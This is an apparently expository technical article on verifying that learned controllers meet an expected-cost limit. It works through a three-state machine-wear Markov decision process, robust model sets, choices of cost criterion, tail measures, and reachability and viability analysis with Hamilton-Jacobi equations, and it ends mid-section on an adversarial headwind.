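# Verifying achievable expected cost for safety-critical learned controllers

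## What it means for a controller to meet a required cost

A controller is a rule that turns observations of a system into actions on it, such as opening a valve, braking, or stopping a machine for repair. Engineers now train many controllers, usually as neural networks. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts the rule to improve the total. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) name autonomous driving and energy systems as areas of interest, and attribute limited deployment in high-stakes settings to a lack of rigorous guarantees about behaviour.

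An operator can ask for a guarantee that a system's average cost per run will stay below a stated limit. The cost of a run is the total of the costs the operator assigns to everything that matters in it, including downtime and damage. Verifying achievable expected cost means finding out whether any controller could meet the limit, whether a particular trained controller does, and how much the answers depend on a description of the system that may be wrong.

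### States, actions and costs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a cost $c(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. For example, if an old machine wears faster than a new one, the state has to include the machine's age for the assumption to hold.

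A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Engineers call a policy a controller, and a learned controller is a policy produced by training. Some policies always choose the same action in a given state, while others choose at random with fixed probabilities.

The discount factor sets the weight of later costs. A cost that falls $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a cost ten steps away counts for about 35 percent. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a run has no end. The expected cost of a policy from a starting state $s$ is the average of this discounted total over all chance outcomes:

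$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The policy's value function, $V^{\pi}$, gives the expected cost from each state. Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses rewards instead of costs and calls the discounted total of the rewards the return. If each reward is the negative of the corresponding cost, the expected return from state $s$ is $-V^{\pi}(s)$. An upper bound on cost is therefore a lower bound on return, so "cost at most 15" is the same requirement as "return at least −15".

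Nobody has to add up an infinite sum to find the value function. The cost from a state is the cost of the next step plus the discounted cost from wherever that step leads, and this gives one equation for each state, the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, defines the optimal cost $J^*(s)$ as the minimum expected cost from state $s$ over all policies. This cost satisfies a similar Bellman equation, with the minimum over actions in place of the average. He states that this equation has exactly one solution when the problem is discounted and has finitely many states. A fixed policy is the special case in which each state allows only one choice, so the Bellman equations for a trained controller also have exactly one solution, which is its expected cost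 in the model.

### A machine that wears out

For example, a machine can be in one of three states, Normal, Worn or Failed, and only the Worn state involves a decision.

| State | Action | Cost | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no choice | 1 | Normal with probability 0.9, Worn with probability 0.1 |
| Worn | repair | 5 | Normal |
| Worn | continue | 1 | Failed with probability 0.2, Worn with probability 0.8 |
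| Failed | no choice | 100, once | the run ends |

The discount factor is 0.9. A trained controller repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.95 and lets it continue with probability 0.05. The operator requires an expected cost of at most 15 when the machine starts in Normal.

Write $N$ and $W$ for the controller's expected cost from Normal and from Worn. The cost from Failed is 100, since the run stops there. The two Bellman equations are

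$$N = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9N + 0.1W)$$

$$W = 0.95\,(5 + 0.9N) + 0.05\,\big(1 + 0.9\,(0.2\times 100 + 0.8W)\big)$$

Collecting terms gives $0.19N = 1 + 0.09W$ and $0.964W = 5.70 + 0.855N$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $0.559W = 10.20$, so $W = 18.25$ and $N = 13.91$. The controller therefore meets the requirement in this model by a margin of 1.09.

Repeated substitution gives the same numbers and is closer to what a computer does when there are thousands of states. It starts with $N = W = 0$, keeps the cost from Failed at 100, and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides. The first round gives $N = 1$ and $W = 5.70$, and the second gives $N = 2.32$ and $W = 6.76$. The value for Normal is 12.20 after twenty rounds and 13.84 after fifty. Each round adds the cost of one more future step, and the discount makes these additions shrink towards zero.

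The requirement includes the starting state. The same controller in the same model has an expected cost of 18.25 from Worn, so an operator who wanted an expected cost of at most 15 from either state would have to reject it.

### Four questions about one limit

"The controller meets the limit" can be an answer to any of four questions, and people often run them together:

1. Can any allowed controller meet the limit in the model?
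2. Does this trained controller meet it in the model?
3. Does this controller meet it in every model of a given set?
4. Does this controller meet it in the world?

Whether any controller can meet the limit depends on the machine and the price list, not on training. A cost level is achievable from a given state if at least one allowed controller meets it there. The best and worst achievable costs are the lowest and highest expected costs over all allowed controllers. In the example, the trained controller has an expected cost of 13.91, so 15 is achievable. If training had produced a controller with an expected cost of 16, the engineer would not have known whether to train for longer or to tell the operator that no controller could meet the contract's limit. Distinguishing these cases requires a calculation over all allowed controllers.

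Whether a limit is achievable depends on which controllers are allowed. A controller that sees the machine's true state can generally do better than one that relies on an unreliable wear sensor, so a limit may be achievable with the true state but not with the sensor.

The two equations above settled whether this controller meets the limit in the model. Nobody can write out one equation per state for a neural network acting on continuous measurements, so people have mostly measured performance instead. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that measured performance comes without theoretical guarantees. They seek proven upper and lower bounds on the expected total reward of one trained network whose sensor readings contain random noise. Their proofs use certificates, which are functions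 that satisfy the Bellman equation as an inequality. They also consider the probability that the total reward of a single run falls beyond some threshold, since a bound on the expected total does not guarantee that each run will stay within it.

Many verification tools for neural networks check individual actions rather than expected cost. In their survey, Marzari and his co-authors describe a large and mature class of "step-wise" methods, which check whether a network could select an unsafe action in some region of its inputs, without considering what happens afterward. If "continue in Worn" were listed as unsafe for the worn machine, such a check would reject a controller whose expected cost is within the limit. Conversely, they warn that a policy that is robust at every step can still violate safety through errors that compound over a long run.

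Simulation can only estimate the figure of 13.91. It runs the controller in the model many times and averages the totals, so the result depends on which runs happen to occur. The estimate is least reliable when a large cost is rare. In each step that the machine spends in Worn, it fails with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and it spends only about one step in eleven there, so it fails roughly once in a thousand steps. About 40 percent of all batches of twenty runs of fifty steps would contain no failure, and their averages would leave out the charge of 100. More runs shrink the error, but a 95 percent interval around the average still misses the true value in about one batch in twenty. The Bellman equations weigh every possible run by its probability, including the runs that no simulation happened to produce. Marzari and colleagues point out more generally that empirical validation alone cannot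 rule out rare failures. However, formal verification, which can show that failures are absent, scales poorly, while black-box methods only sample the system's behaviour, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

A proof in one model can be of little use if the model's numbers are guesses. Suppose the engineer estimated the wear probability of 0.1 from a short maintenance log, and 0.15 would fit the log almost as well. With 0.15, the equation for Worn stays the same, and the one for Normal becomes $N = 1 + 0.9\,(0.85N + 0.15W)$. The solution is now $N = 15.60$, so the same controller breaks the limit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory of such cases, warns that expected cost depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and that it is unclear whether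 a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities also does well under similar ones.

The remedy in that theory is to replace the single model with a model set of all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, and to evaluate the policy by its worst result over the set. The controller in the example passes if the wear probability is exactly 0.1 but fails for any set that includes 0.15. Worst-case evaluation of a fixed policy is useful even to people who don't intend to compute a better one. For example, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites a comparison of the worst-case costs of two existing screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

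A claim that a controller meets the limit for every model in a set is incomplete unless it specifies how the unknown probabilities can vary. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026), an opponent sees the controller's action, then chooses the probabilities from the set for that state and action to maximize expected cost. The opponent can thus make every probability as bad as its own range permits, all at once. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also allows sets in which several probabilities depend on shared variables. For example, if thicker oil made a machine wear more slowly but fail more often once worn, the wear rate and the failure rate could not both be at their worst. A set that let them vary separately would overstate the worst cost. The claim also needs to specify whether the true probabilities are unknown but constant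 or can drift from one step to the next.

The answers are related. If this controller meets the limit in the model, then the limit is achievable in that model. If the limit is not achievable, no amount of training will produce a controller that meets it. If the controller meets the limit throughout a set of models, it also meets the limit in the engineer's best estimate, provided the set contains that estimate.

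A result proved for the set of models applies to the real machine only if the machine is in that set, and no calculation on the models can establish that. For example, each repair might work a little less well than the one before. The machine's behavior would then depend on its past repairs, which the three states don't record, so no choice of probabilities in the table would describe it, however wide their ranges. Or a failure might cost 300 because it also stops the machine next door. Most methods in the survey by Marzari et al. assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, but deployed systems face model mismatch, disturbances and changing conditions. The survey leaves open whether a guarantee should cover the policy, the policy together with its environment, or a whole set of environments, and how to make the broader guarantees tractable.

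## Writing the cost requirement

An operator who asks for an expected cost of at most 15 must specify the period over which to count costs, how heavily to weight later costs, where the machine starts and what cost to assign to a failure. These choices determine what a certificate covers and what its proof has to show.

### How long costs count

The four usual criteria give very different figures for the same trained controller starting from Normal. In the table, $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$.

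| Criterion | Formula | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}c_t\big]$ | 70.5 for $H=50$ |
| Discounted sum | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\big]$ | 13.91 for $\gamma=0.9$ |
| Total until the run ends | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\text{end}}c_t\big]$ | 1,540 |
| Long-run average | $\lim_{H\to\infty}\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}c_t\big]$ | 1.45 per step, if a new machine replaces each failed one |

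A finite-horizon proof works backward from the last step, with a separate value for each state and each number of steps left. It does not cover anything after the last step. For example, on that step, continuing with a Worn machine costs 1 and repairing it costs 5, and any failure caused by continuing falls outside the period.

The discounted sum asks least of a proof. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the sum cannot exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

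Total cost has no such ceiling, so the proof must first show that runs end, and soon enough on average for the total to be finite. One way is to find a non-negative function of the state whose expected value falls by at least 1 at every step until the run ends. Its starting value then bounds the average length of a run. For the trained controller, one such function is 1,060 in Normal and 1,050 in Worn. From Worn, for example, the next value averages 0.95 × 1,060 + 0.04 × 1,050 = 1,049, which is 1 less than the current value. A controller that always repaired would never end its run, and its undiscounted equations, $N=10+W$ and $W=5+N$, have no finite solution.

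Total cost suits tasks that end in success, such as a drive to a destination. For the machine, it perversely ranks a controller that never repairs above the trained controller. The first fails after 15 steps on average and incurs a total cost of 115, while the trained controller incurs 1,540 over a much longer working life.

Proving a long-run average cost requires finding a rate $g$ and a function $h$ such that $g+h(s)$ equals the expected cost of the next step plus the expected next value of $h$, and checking whether the rate depends on the starting state. If failure ends the run permanently, the average over unlimited time is zero regardless of the cost of failure, so the table assumes replacement. This criterion gets less attention in work on safe reinforcement learning. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes mean-valued limits alongside discounted ones, but in *A Survey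 of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations using finite horizons, with a discount wherever costs add up over a run. They note that the key ideas extend to infinite and undiscounted problems.

### What discounting hides

Every step the machine spends in Worn carries a 0.01 chance of failure, and the machine keeps returning to Worn, so it eventually fails with certainty. The average time to failure follows from two equations, one for each starting state:

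$$T_N = 1+0.9\,T_N+0.1\,T_W,\qquad T_W = 1+0.95\,T_N+0.04\,T_W$$

The first gives $T_N=10+T_W$. Substituting this into the second gives $0.01\,T_W=10.5$, so $T_W=1{,}050$ and $T_N=1{,}060$.

We can find what failure adds to the discounted cost by setting every cost except the 100 to zero. The Bellman equations become $0.19N=0.09W$ and $0.964W=0.9+0.855N$, which give $W=1.61$ and $N=0.76$. The charge of 100, which is certain to be incurred, therefore contributes 0.76 to a cost of 13.91.

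The discount can also be read as a random stopping time, as *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for the discounted chance of reaching safety. If the run stops after each step with probability 0.1, it lasts ten steps on average, and the machine has a 0.76 percent chance of failing before the run ends. The certified figure therefore covers roughly ten steps of operation, not the machine's whole life.

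Discounting shrinks the running costs too, from 1,440 to 13.14. Failure's share of the total is 5.5 percent with discounting and 6.5 percent without, so the small share comes mainly from the price list. The discounted total hides how likely failure is over a long period, but not whether failure is possible. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for systems without randomness, the discounted risk is $\gamma$ raised to the time of failure, which is zero only if the system never fails.

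A discounted bound does limit the probability of failure over a fixed period, but the limit weakens quickly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that any failure within $T$ steps has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$. In the example this gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure within }T\text{ steps})\le 0.0076\times 0.9^{-T}$$

For failure within ten steps, the bound is 2.2 percent and the true probability is 0.85 percent. By step 47 the bound exceeds 100 percent, although the true probability of failure within fifty steps is only 4.5 percent. Within a thousand steps, the true probability is 61 percent.

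A discount factor closer to 1 helps. *ProSh* (2025), which presents a method for keeping learned controllers within a cost limit, notes that practitioners often discount the safety cost less than the reward. But with two different factors, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the present state. This is a problem for training but not for evaluating a fixed controller, whose discounted cost and reward can be calculated separately.

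### Starting state, price and limit

A requirement can apply to one starting state or to a distribution over several. Wachi and colleagues define the cost for a distribution as the average of the costs from its states. If one machine in five starts in Worn, the trained controller's cost is 0.8 × 13.91 + 0.2 × 18.25 ≈ 14.8. This is within the limit, although the cost from Worn alone exceeds it. A proof that bounds the cost from every state covers all distributions, whereas a proof for a single distribution has to be redone when the mix of machines changes.

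Each unit of the failure penalty $F$ adds 0.0076 to the trained controller's discounted cost, so raising the penalty from 100 to 300 raises that cost from 13.91 to 15.43 and breaks the limit. A penalty that is too low makes failure preferable to repair. Starting from Worn, a controller that never repairs has an expected cost of $(1+0.18F)/0.28$, while one that always repairs has an expected cost of 16.97 whatever the penalty. Never repairing therefore has the lower expected cost when $F$ is below about 20.8.

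Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested nine published reward functions for self-driving cars in this way. They calculated the crash rate at which each function scores driving and staying parked equally. Seven of the nine scored a drive that crashes halfway higher than staying parked. All nine break-even crash rates were at least as high as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, although one function came from a racing game and shouldn't be held to that standard. An operator can judge an implied crash rate more easily than a crash penalty in arbitrary units.

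In a discounted problem, the penalty for failure may also have to grow with the delay before failure. Massiani and colleagues study systems that can pass a point after which failure is unavoidable but still up to $T_f$ steps away. A large enough finite penalty makes the best controller avoid that point, but the penalty their proof requires grows in proportion to $\gamma^{-T_f}$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a delay of fifty steps, that factor is about 194.

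The limit depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same controller has a discounted cost of 132.5, so a limit of 15 would be meaningless. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a permitted rate per step into a discounted limit by dividing it by $1-\gamma$, so 0.1 dangerous actions per step becomes 10 at $\gamma=0.99$. This assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly over time, but machine failures aren't. When failed machines are replaced, the trained controller has one failure every 1,061 steps, which converts to a discounted count of 0.0094 at $\gamma=0.9$. The actual count starting from a new machine is 0.0077, because a new machine cannot fail immediately. A discounted limit of 0.008 would therefore accept this controller even though its long-run failure rate is too high.

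### Means and tails

An average gives little information about how costs vary between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which one action earns a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of damage, and the other ends the run. If the limit on expected damage is 5, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each step. Damage then averages 5 per run, but one run in six does none and about one in eighteen does more than 15.

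The worn machine also has rare runs with a very high cost. With probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, it wears out on its first step and fails on its second. That run costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 100 = 82.9, more than five times the limit. The expected cost includes such runs, but gives them so little weight that ordinary savings can cancel them out. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, overstate this problem when they object that the expected discounted payoff ignores catastrophes of low probability.

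Three other requirements often accompany a limit on the mean. Write $C$ for the cost of one run.

**A bound on failure probability** limits the chance of entering a set $F$ of failure states within a stated period:

$$\mathbb{P}(s_t\in F\text{ for some }t\le T)\le\delta$$

A limit on the probability of failure within a set period is the better requirement when nobody can defend a price for the failure, as with a death. The period matters because the trained controller's failure probability over unlimited time is 1. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2018) shows that the best achievable probability of staying within constraints can be calculated backward in time, much as with the Bellman equation.

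An expected cost can stand in for the probability of failure if each step in a failure state costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The two are equal only if failure can happen at most once per run and costs are not discounted, although *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats them as the same. If failure can happen more than once, the undiscounted expected cost is an upper bound on the probability, as Wachi and colleagues note, because a run that enters a failure state three times is counted three times.

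**A tail bound** limits the chance that a run's cost exceeds a threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>\eta)\le\varepsilon$$

A tail bound suits a fixed budget where any overrun is equally bad. An electric car has to reach a charging station on the energy in its battery, and low average consumption doesn't help on a trip where the battery runs out. When costs cannot be negative, a bound on the mean already gives a weak tail bound, since $\mathbb{P}(C\ge\eta)\le\mathbb{E}[C]/\eta$. For the trained controller, this limits the chance of a cost of 75 or more to at most 18.5 percent. The true chance is 0.19 percent, because only a failure on the second or third step costs that much.

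**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The minimizing $z$ is the cost at which the worst runs begin. A limit on CVaR is better when the size of an overrun matters, for instance to an operator who must hold enough cash for bad years. The trained controller's CVaR at $\alpha=0.001$ is 82.9, because the worst thousandth of runs are exactly those that fail on the second step.

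A still stricter requirement is that a run stay within the limit with probability 1, which *Saute RL* (2022) describes as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR. The trained controller could not meet it for any limit below 82.9. Tail measures of discounted cost give late failures as little weight as the mean does, because a failure at step 50 adds only 0.5 to the discounted cost of its run.

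### The reward used in training

Engineers often choose a training reward because it makes learning faster. If success comes only at the end of a long drive, a program gets little information about which of its actions helped, so engineers use reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour they expect to help. Knox and colleagues confidently identified reward shaping in 13 of 19 publications on learned driving, with rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the 13 publications, and none of the eight explained which part of the reward was there for shaping.

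Suppose an engineer training the machine's controller gives a bonus of 3 for each repair. The repair cost in the program is then 2 instead of 5, and the trained controller's expected cost under the training reward is 11.49. A proof based on that reward could certify that the controller meets a limit of 12, even though its real expected cost is 13.91.

Shaping does no such damage if the engineer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero once the run ends, and trains on the cost $c+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Over a run, all the added terms cancel except the first, so every controller's expected cost from state $s$ changes by $-\Phi(s)$. If $\Phi$ is 2 in Normal, the trained controller's expected cost from there drops to 11.91, and the operator's limit of 15 becomes 13. The ranking of controllers stays the same, and anyone who knows $\Phi$ can recover the real cost.

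The discount factor may also have been chosen to help training. Nearly all the driving papers discounted future reward. Knox and colleagues attribute this to current training practice, but consider an undiscounted total the correct specification for drives that end. All eight groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way reflects what worked in training, so the cost to be certified should be written separately, preferably before training starts.

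### One limit or several

The main argument for a single limit on expected cost is that expected costs add. When two costs share a discount factor, the expected value of their weighted sum is the weighted sum of their expected values, which Wachi and colleagues give as one reason for the formulation's popularity. The operator can therefore weigh repairs against failures on one scale. Two machines that each meet a limit of 15 have a joint expected cost of at most 30, even if their failures are linked. Tail probabilities are harder to combine because the result depends on how the overruns are linked. If each machine has a 1 percent chance of overrunning its budget, the chance that at least one does is between 1 and 2 percent.

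*ProSh* gives a small example that supports limiting average cost. The limit is 0.5, and the best policy that meets it chooses between two actions with equal probability. A method that required every path to stay within the limit would reject this policy, and so achieve less reward than the requirement allows.

Adding costs together assumes an acceptable rate for trading one off against another. The trade-offs between crashes and other outcomes implied by the driving rewards suggest that engineers can easily get this rate badly wrong without noticing.

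Safety engineers also object that a single limit allows a controller to cause more failures as long as its expected cost stays within the limit. A controller that continues in Worn 13 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent, has an expected cost of 14.94 and still meets the limit, but its machine fails after 383 steps on average instead of 1,060.

Raising the penalty for failure would exclude that controller, but a penalty alone is a poor way to set a permitted level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best controller within the permitted risk takes a rewarding but fatal action with probability 0.1. If a penalty replaces the risk limit, the best controller always takes the action when the penalty is below 10 and never takes it when the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability scores the same, so no penalty makes 0.1 the single best choice.

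Brázdil and colleagues instead keep the expected payoff as the objective and add a separate limit on the probability of failure. This makes training harder because the program has to satisfy both, but certifying a finished controller against a second limit takes only a second calculation. An operator concerned about how often machines fail can therefore set that limit directly, such as at most a 5 percent chance of failure in fifty steps. The trained controller meets this limit, with a 4.5 percent chance of failure, but the one that continues 13 percent of the time does not.

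## How reachability and viability analysis bound the cost of a path

A path is the sequence of states a system passes through and actions its controller takes in one complete run. An engineer can bound the cost of every path without knowing how likely any of them is. The methods come from reachability analysis, the calculation of which states a system can reach, and viability theory, the study of whether a system can stay within set limits.

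For example, a vehicle on a straight road can stop instantly and drive in either direction at any speed up to 1. Its target is a charging point 2 units away, the cost is the time until it arrives, and the operator's cost limit is 3.

### Reaching a target and staying within limits

A forward reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time. After one unit of time, the vehicle is between 1 and 3 units from the charger. A backward reachable set contains the starting states from which the system can reach a target in the time allowed. With 3 units of time, the set contains every point within 3 units of the charger.

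In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (1999) defines the viability kernel of a set of permitted states as the starting states from which at least one path stays in the set forever. The kernel can be much smaller than the permitted set. For example, a car driving towards a wall at speed 2, with brakes that reduce its speed by 1 per unit of time, needs 2 units of road to stop. If it is 1 unit from the wall, it is therefore already outside the kernel, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) uses viability kernels to plan epidemic control when intensive care capacity is limited.

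The capture basin of a target contains the states from which at least one path reaches the target in finite time without first leaving the permitted set. Aubin works with differential equations that may have several solutions from one starting point, and notes that his methods extend to controlled systems. In such systems, a control is a whole course of commands over time, and each control produces its own path.

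Both sets require only one successful control. Each has a counterpart in which every control must succeed. Suppose the vehicle must stay within 3 units of the charger:

| Set | Starting states from which | For the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Viability kernel | some control stays within the limits | the whole permitted road, since the vehicle can stand still |
| Invariance kernel | every control stays within the limits | none over unlimited time; points within 2 units of the charger over one unit of time |
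| Capture basin | some control reaches the target within the limits | the whole permitted road |
| Absorption basin | every control reaches the target within the limits | only the charger itself |

Research communities name these sets differently. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems*, call a set "maximal" if it requires only one control to succeed and "minimal" if it requires every control to succeed. They also use the duality that some control can reach a set exactly when not every control stays outside it. An algorithm for one kind of set therefore gives the other kind as its complement.

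### The budget as a state

None of these sets mentions cost yet. To include it, we add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. If $f(x,u)$ is the velocity of the state $x$ under command $u$, and $\ell(x,u)$ is the cost per unit of time, the enlarged system is

$$\dot x=f(x,u),\qquad \dot z=-\ell(x,u)$$

The budget starts at the operator's limit and falls as costs arise. The new target pairs each state in the old target with every budget of at least zero. The vehicle can therefore arrive at a cost of at most 3 exactly when it can reach the new target from a starting budget of 3.

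Suppose the vehicle starts at a distance of 2 and drives at full speed. With a budget of 3, it reaches the charger with 1 left, and with a budget of 2, it arrives with nothing left. With a budget of 1.9, it runs out 0.1 units short of the charger. In general, the vehicle can reach the charger from distance $x$ within a budget of $z$ if and only if $z\ge x$, so the capture basin is the region on or above the line $z=x$, which is the graph of the vehicle's best-cost function.

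The same holds for other systems with non-negative costs. If a pair $(x,z)$ is in the capture basin, some path reaches the target and costs at most $z$, so the best cost $V(x)$ is also at most $z$. Conversely, if $z\ge V(x)$ and some path attains the best cost, that path reaches the target with a non-negative budget of $z-V(x)$ left, so $(x,z)$ is in the capture basin. The capture basin is therefore exactly the epigraph of $V$, the region on or above its graph. Aubin proves this for problems that also include a stopping cost, and credits the strategy to Hélène Frankowska.

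*Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* describes an algorithm by Saint-Pierre that builds the capture basin in rounds. It starts with the target and in each round adds every permitted state from which one step can lead into the current collection. Suppose the vehicle moves one unit or stands still at each step, and each step costs 1. The collection starts with the states at distance 0 with any non-negative budget. The first round adds those at distance 1 with a budget of at least 1, and the second adds those at distance 2 with a budget of at least 2. The lowest cost from each distance is the smallest budget in the collection at that distance.

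To compute the worst cost, the algorithm should add a pair only if every possible step leads into the collection. The result is the absorption basin, and its lower edge is the worst-cost function. The vehicle can always stand still and never reach the charger, so its worst cost is infinite. If it had to drive towards the charger at a speed of at least 0.8, the worst cost from a distance of 2 would be 2/0.8 = 2.5. Every controller would then meet the limit of 3, so there would be no need to inspect the trained one.

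When the cost is time, the budget is the time allowed. Liao and colleagues compute the shortest and longest arrival times from every state. The vehicle can arrive within a limit of 3 from exactly the states whose shortest time is at most 3, and it is certain to do so from exactly the states whose longest time is at most 3. The same calculation works for every limit up to the time span it covers, so the operator can change the limit without repeating it.

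### Discounted costs and runs without an end

The worn machine from the earlier sections has no target to reach, and its later costs count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the budget changes at each step according to

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}$$

The unspent budget grows in proportion to its size, which has the same effect as giving later costs less weight. Aubin includes the continuous-time form, $\dot z=\rho z-\ell$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate.

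The budget may now last forever. If a machine stays in Normal, it incurs a cost of 1 per step, and a budget of 10 returns to (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 after each step. For infinite runs, we therefore use the viability kernel instead of the capture basin, to check whether the budget can stay at or above zero. The viability kernel's lower boundary gives the best cost, and the invariance kernel's lower boundary gives the worst.

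To bound the cost of every path under the trained controller, we include each action it might choose and each next state with positive probability. The costliest path from Normal fails on the second step and costs 82.9. A starting budget of 82.9 becomes (82.9 − 1)/0.9 = 91 when the machine reaches Worn. After the controller lets the machine continue, the budget is (91 − 1)/0.9 = 100, which is exactly enough to cover the failure. If the starting budget were any smaller, this path would exceed it.

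The lowest-cost path, which stays in Normal forever, has a cost of 10. This path is possible but has probability zero. Every path the trained controller can take from Normal therefore has a cost between 10 and 82.9.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

In continuous time, the lower edge of the capture basin satisfies a differential equation. Nagumo proved in 1942 that a system can stay in a closed set if, at every boundary point, its velocity points into the set or along its boundary. For a controlled system, at least one available velocity at each such point has to do so.

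On the lower edge of the capture basin, the remaining budget equals the best cost. The best control moves the system along this edge, and any worse control takes it below. If the vehicle drives at full speed from $(2,2)$, distance and budget both fall at rate 1, and the vehicle follows the line $z=x$ down to the charger. At half speed, the budget falls twice as fast as the distance, and the vehicle can no longer arrive in time.

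The slack is $z-V(x)$, which changes at the rate $-\ell(x,u)-\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u)$, where $\nabla V$ is the gradient of the best cost. This rate is zero under the best control and no greater than zero under any other. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation expresses both facts:

$$\min_u\big\{\ell(x,u)+\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u)\big\}=0$$

This equation is the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation for the optimal cost. It holds outside the target, and $V=0$ on the target. For the worst cost, a maximum over $u$ replaces the minimum. With discounting, the right-hand side is $\rho V(x)$ instead of zero.

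For the vehicle, $\ell=1$ and $f=u$ with $|u|\le 1$. The minimum is $1-|V'(x)|$, so the best cost changes by 1 for each unit of distance. The best cost is zero at the charger, so $V(x)=|x|$.

The best cost can have kinks, where its gradient does not exist. For example, with chargers at −1 and 1, the best cost between them is $1-|x|$, which has a kink at the midpoint. A zigzag that rises from 0 to 0.5, falls back to 0 at the midpoint, and then repeats also satisfies the equation away from its kinks, because its slope there is 1 or −1. Yet it gives a cost of zero at the midpoint, which is one unit from either charger. Requiring a viscosity solution, which must satisfy additional inequalities at kinks, excludes such functions. Under the usual assumptions, the viscosity solution is unique and equals the best cost.

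### What the equations assume

The usual assumptions include Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the velocity $f$ can change as the state changes. Without it, the same state and commands could lead to several different paths. A limit on how fast $f$ can grow also prevents the system from reaching infinity in finite time.

Other assumptions ensure that some path attains the best cost. If the vehicle could drive at any speed below 1 but not at 1, it could arrive in a time arbitrarily close to 2, but never in exactly 2. The capture basin would then lack its lower edge. Including the top speed in the permitted range solves this. Viability theory also assumes convexity, which means that if two velocities are available, all mixtures of them are available too. A vehicle that could drive only at full speed forwards or backwards could stay very near a point by switching quickly, but could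 not stay exactly there.

Aubin's uniqueness result also requires the budget to run out in finite time unless the system reaches the target. To see why, suppose the cost is 1 per unit of distance instead of time. The best cost is still $|x|$, but standing still now adds no cost. The equation becomes $\min_u\{|u|+V'(x)\,u\}=0$, and $V=0$ satisfies it everywhere, since $u=0$ gives the minimum. Someone who solved it without checking the assumption might conclude that the vehicle can reach the charger at zero cost.

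### An opponent who pushes back

Now let a headwind push the vehicle away from the charger at a speed of up to 0.5. We treat the wind as an opponent who tries to maximize the cost, and call the lowest cost the controller can guarantee $W(x)$. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, with $d$ for the opponent's choice:

$$\min_u\max_d\big\{\ell(x,u,d)+\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x,u,d)\big\}=0$$

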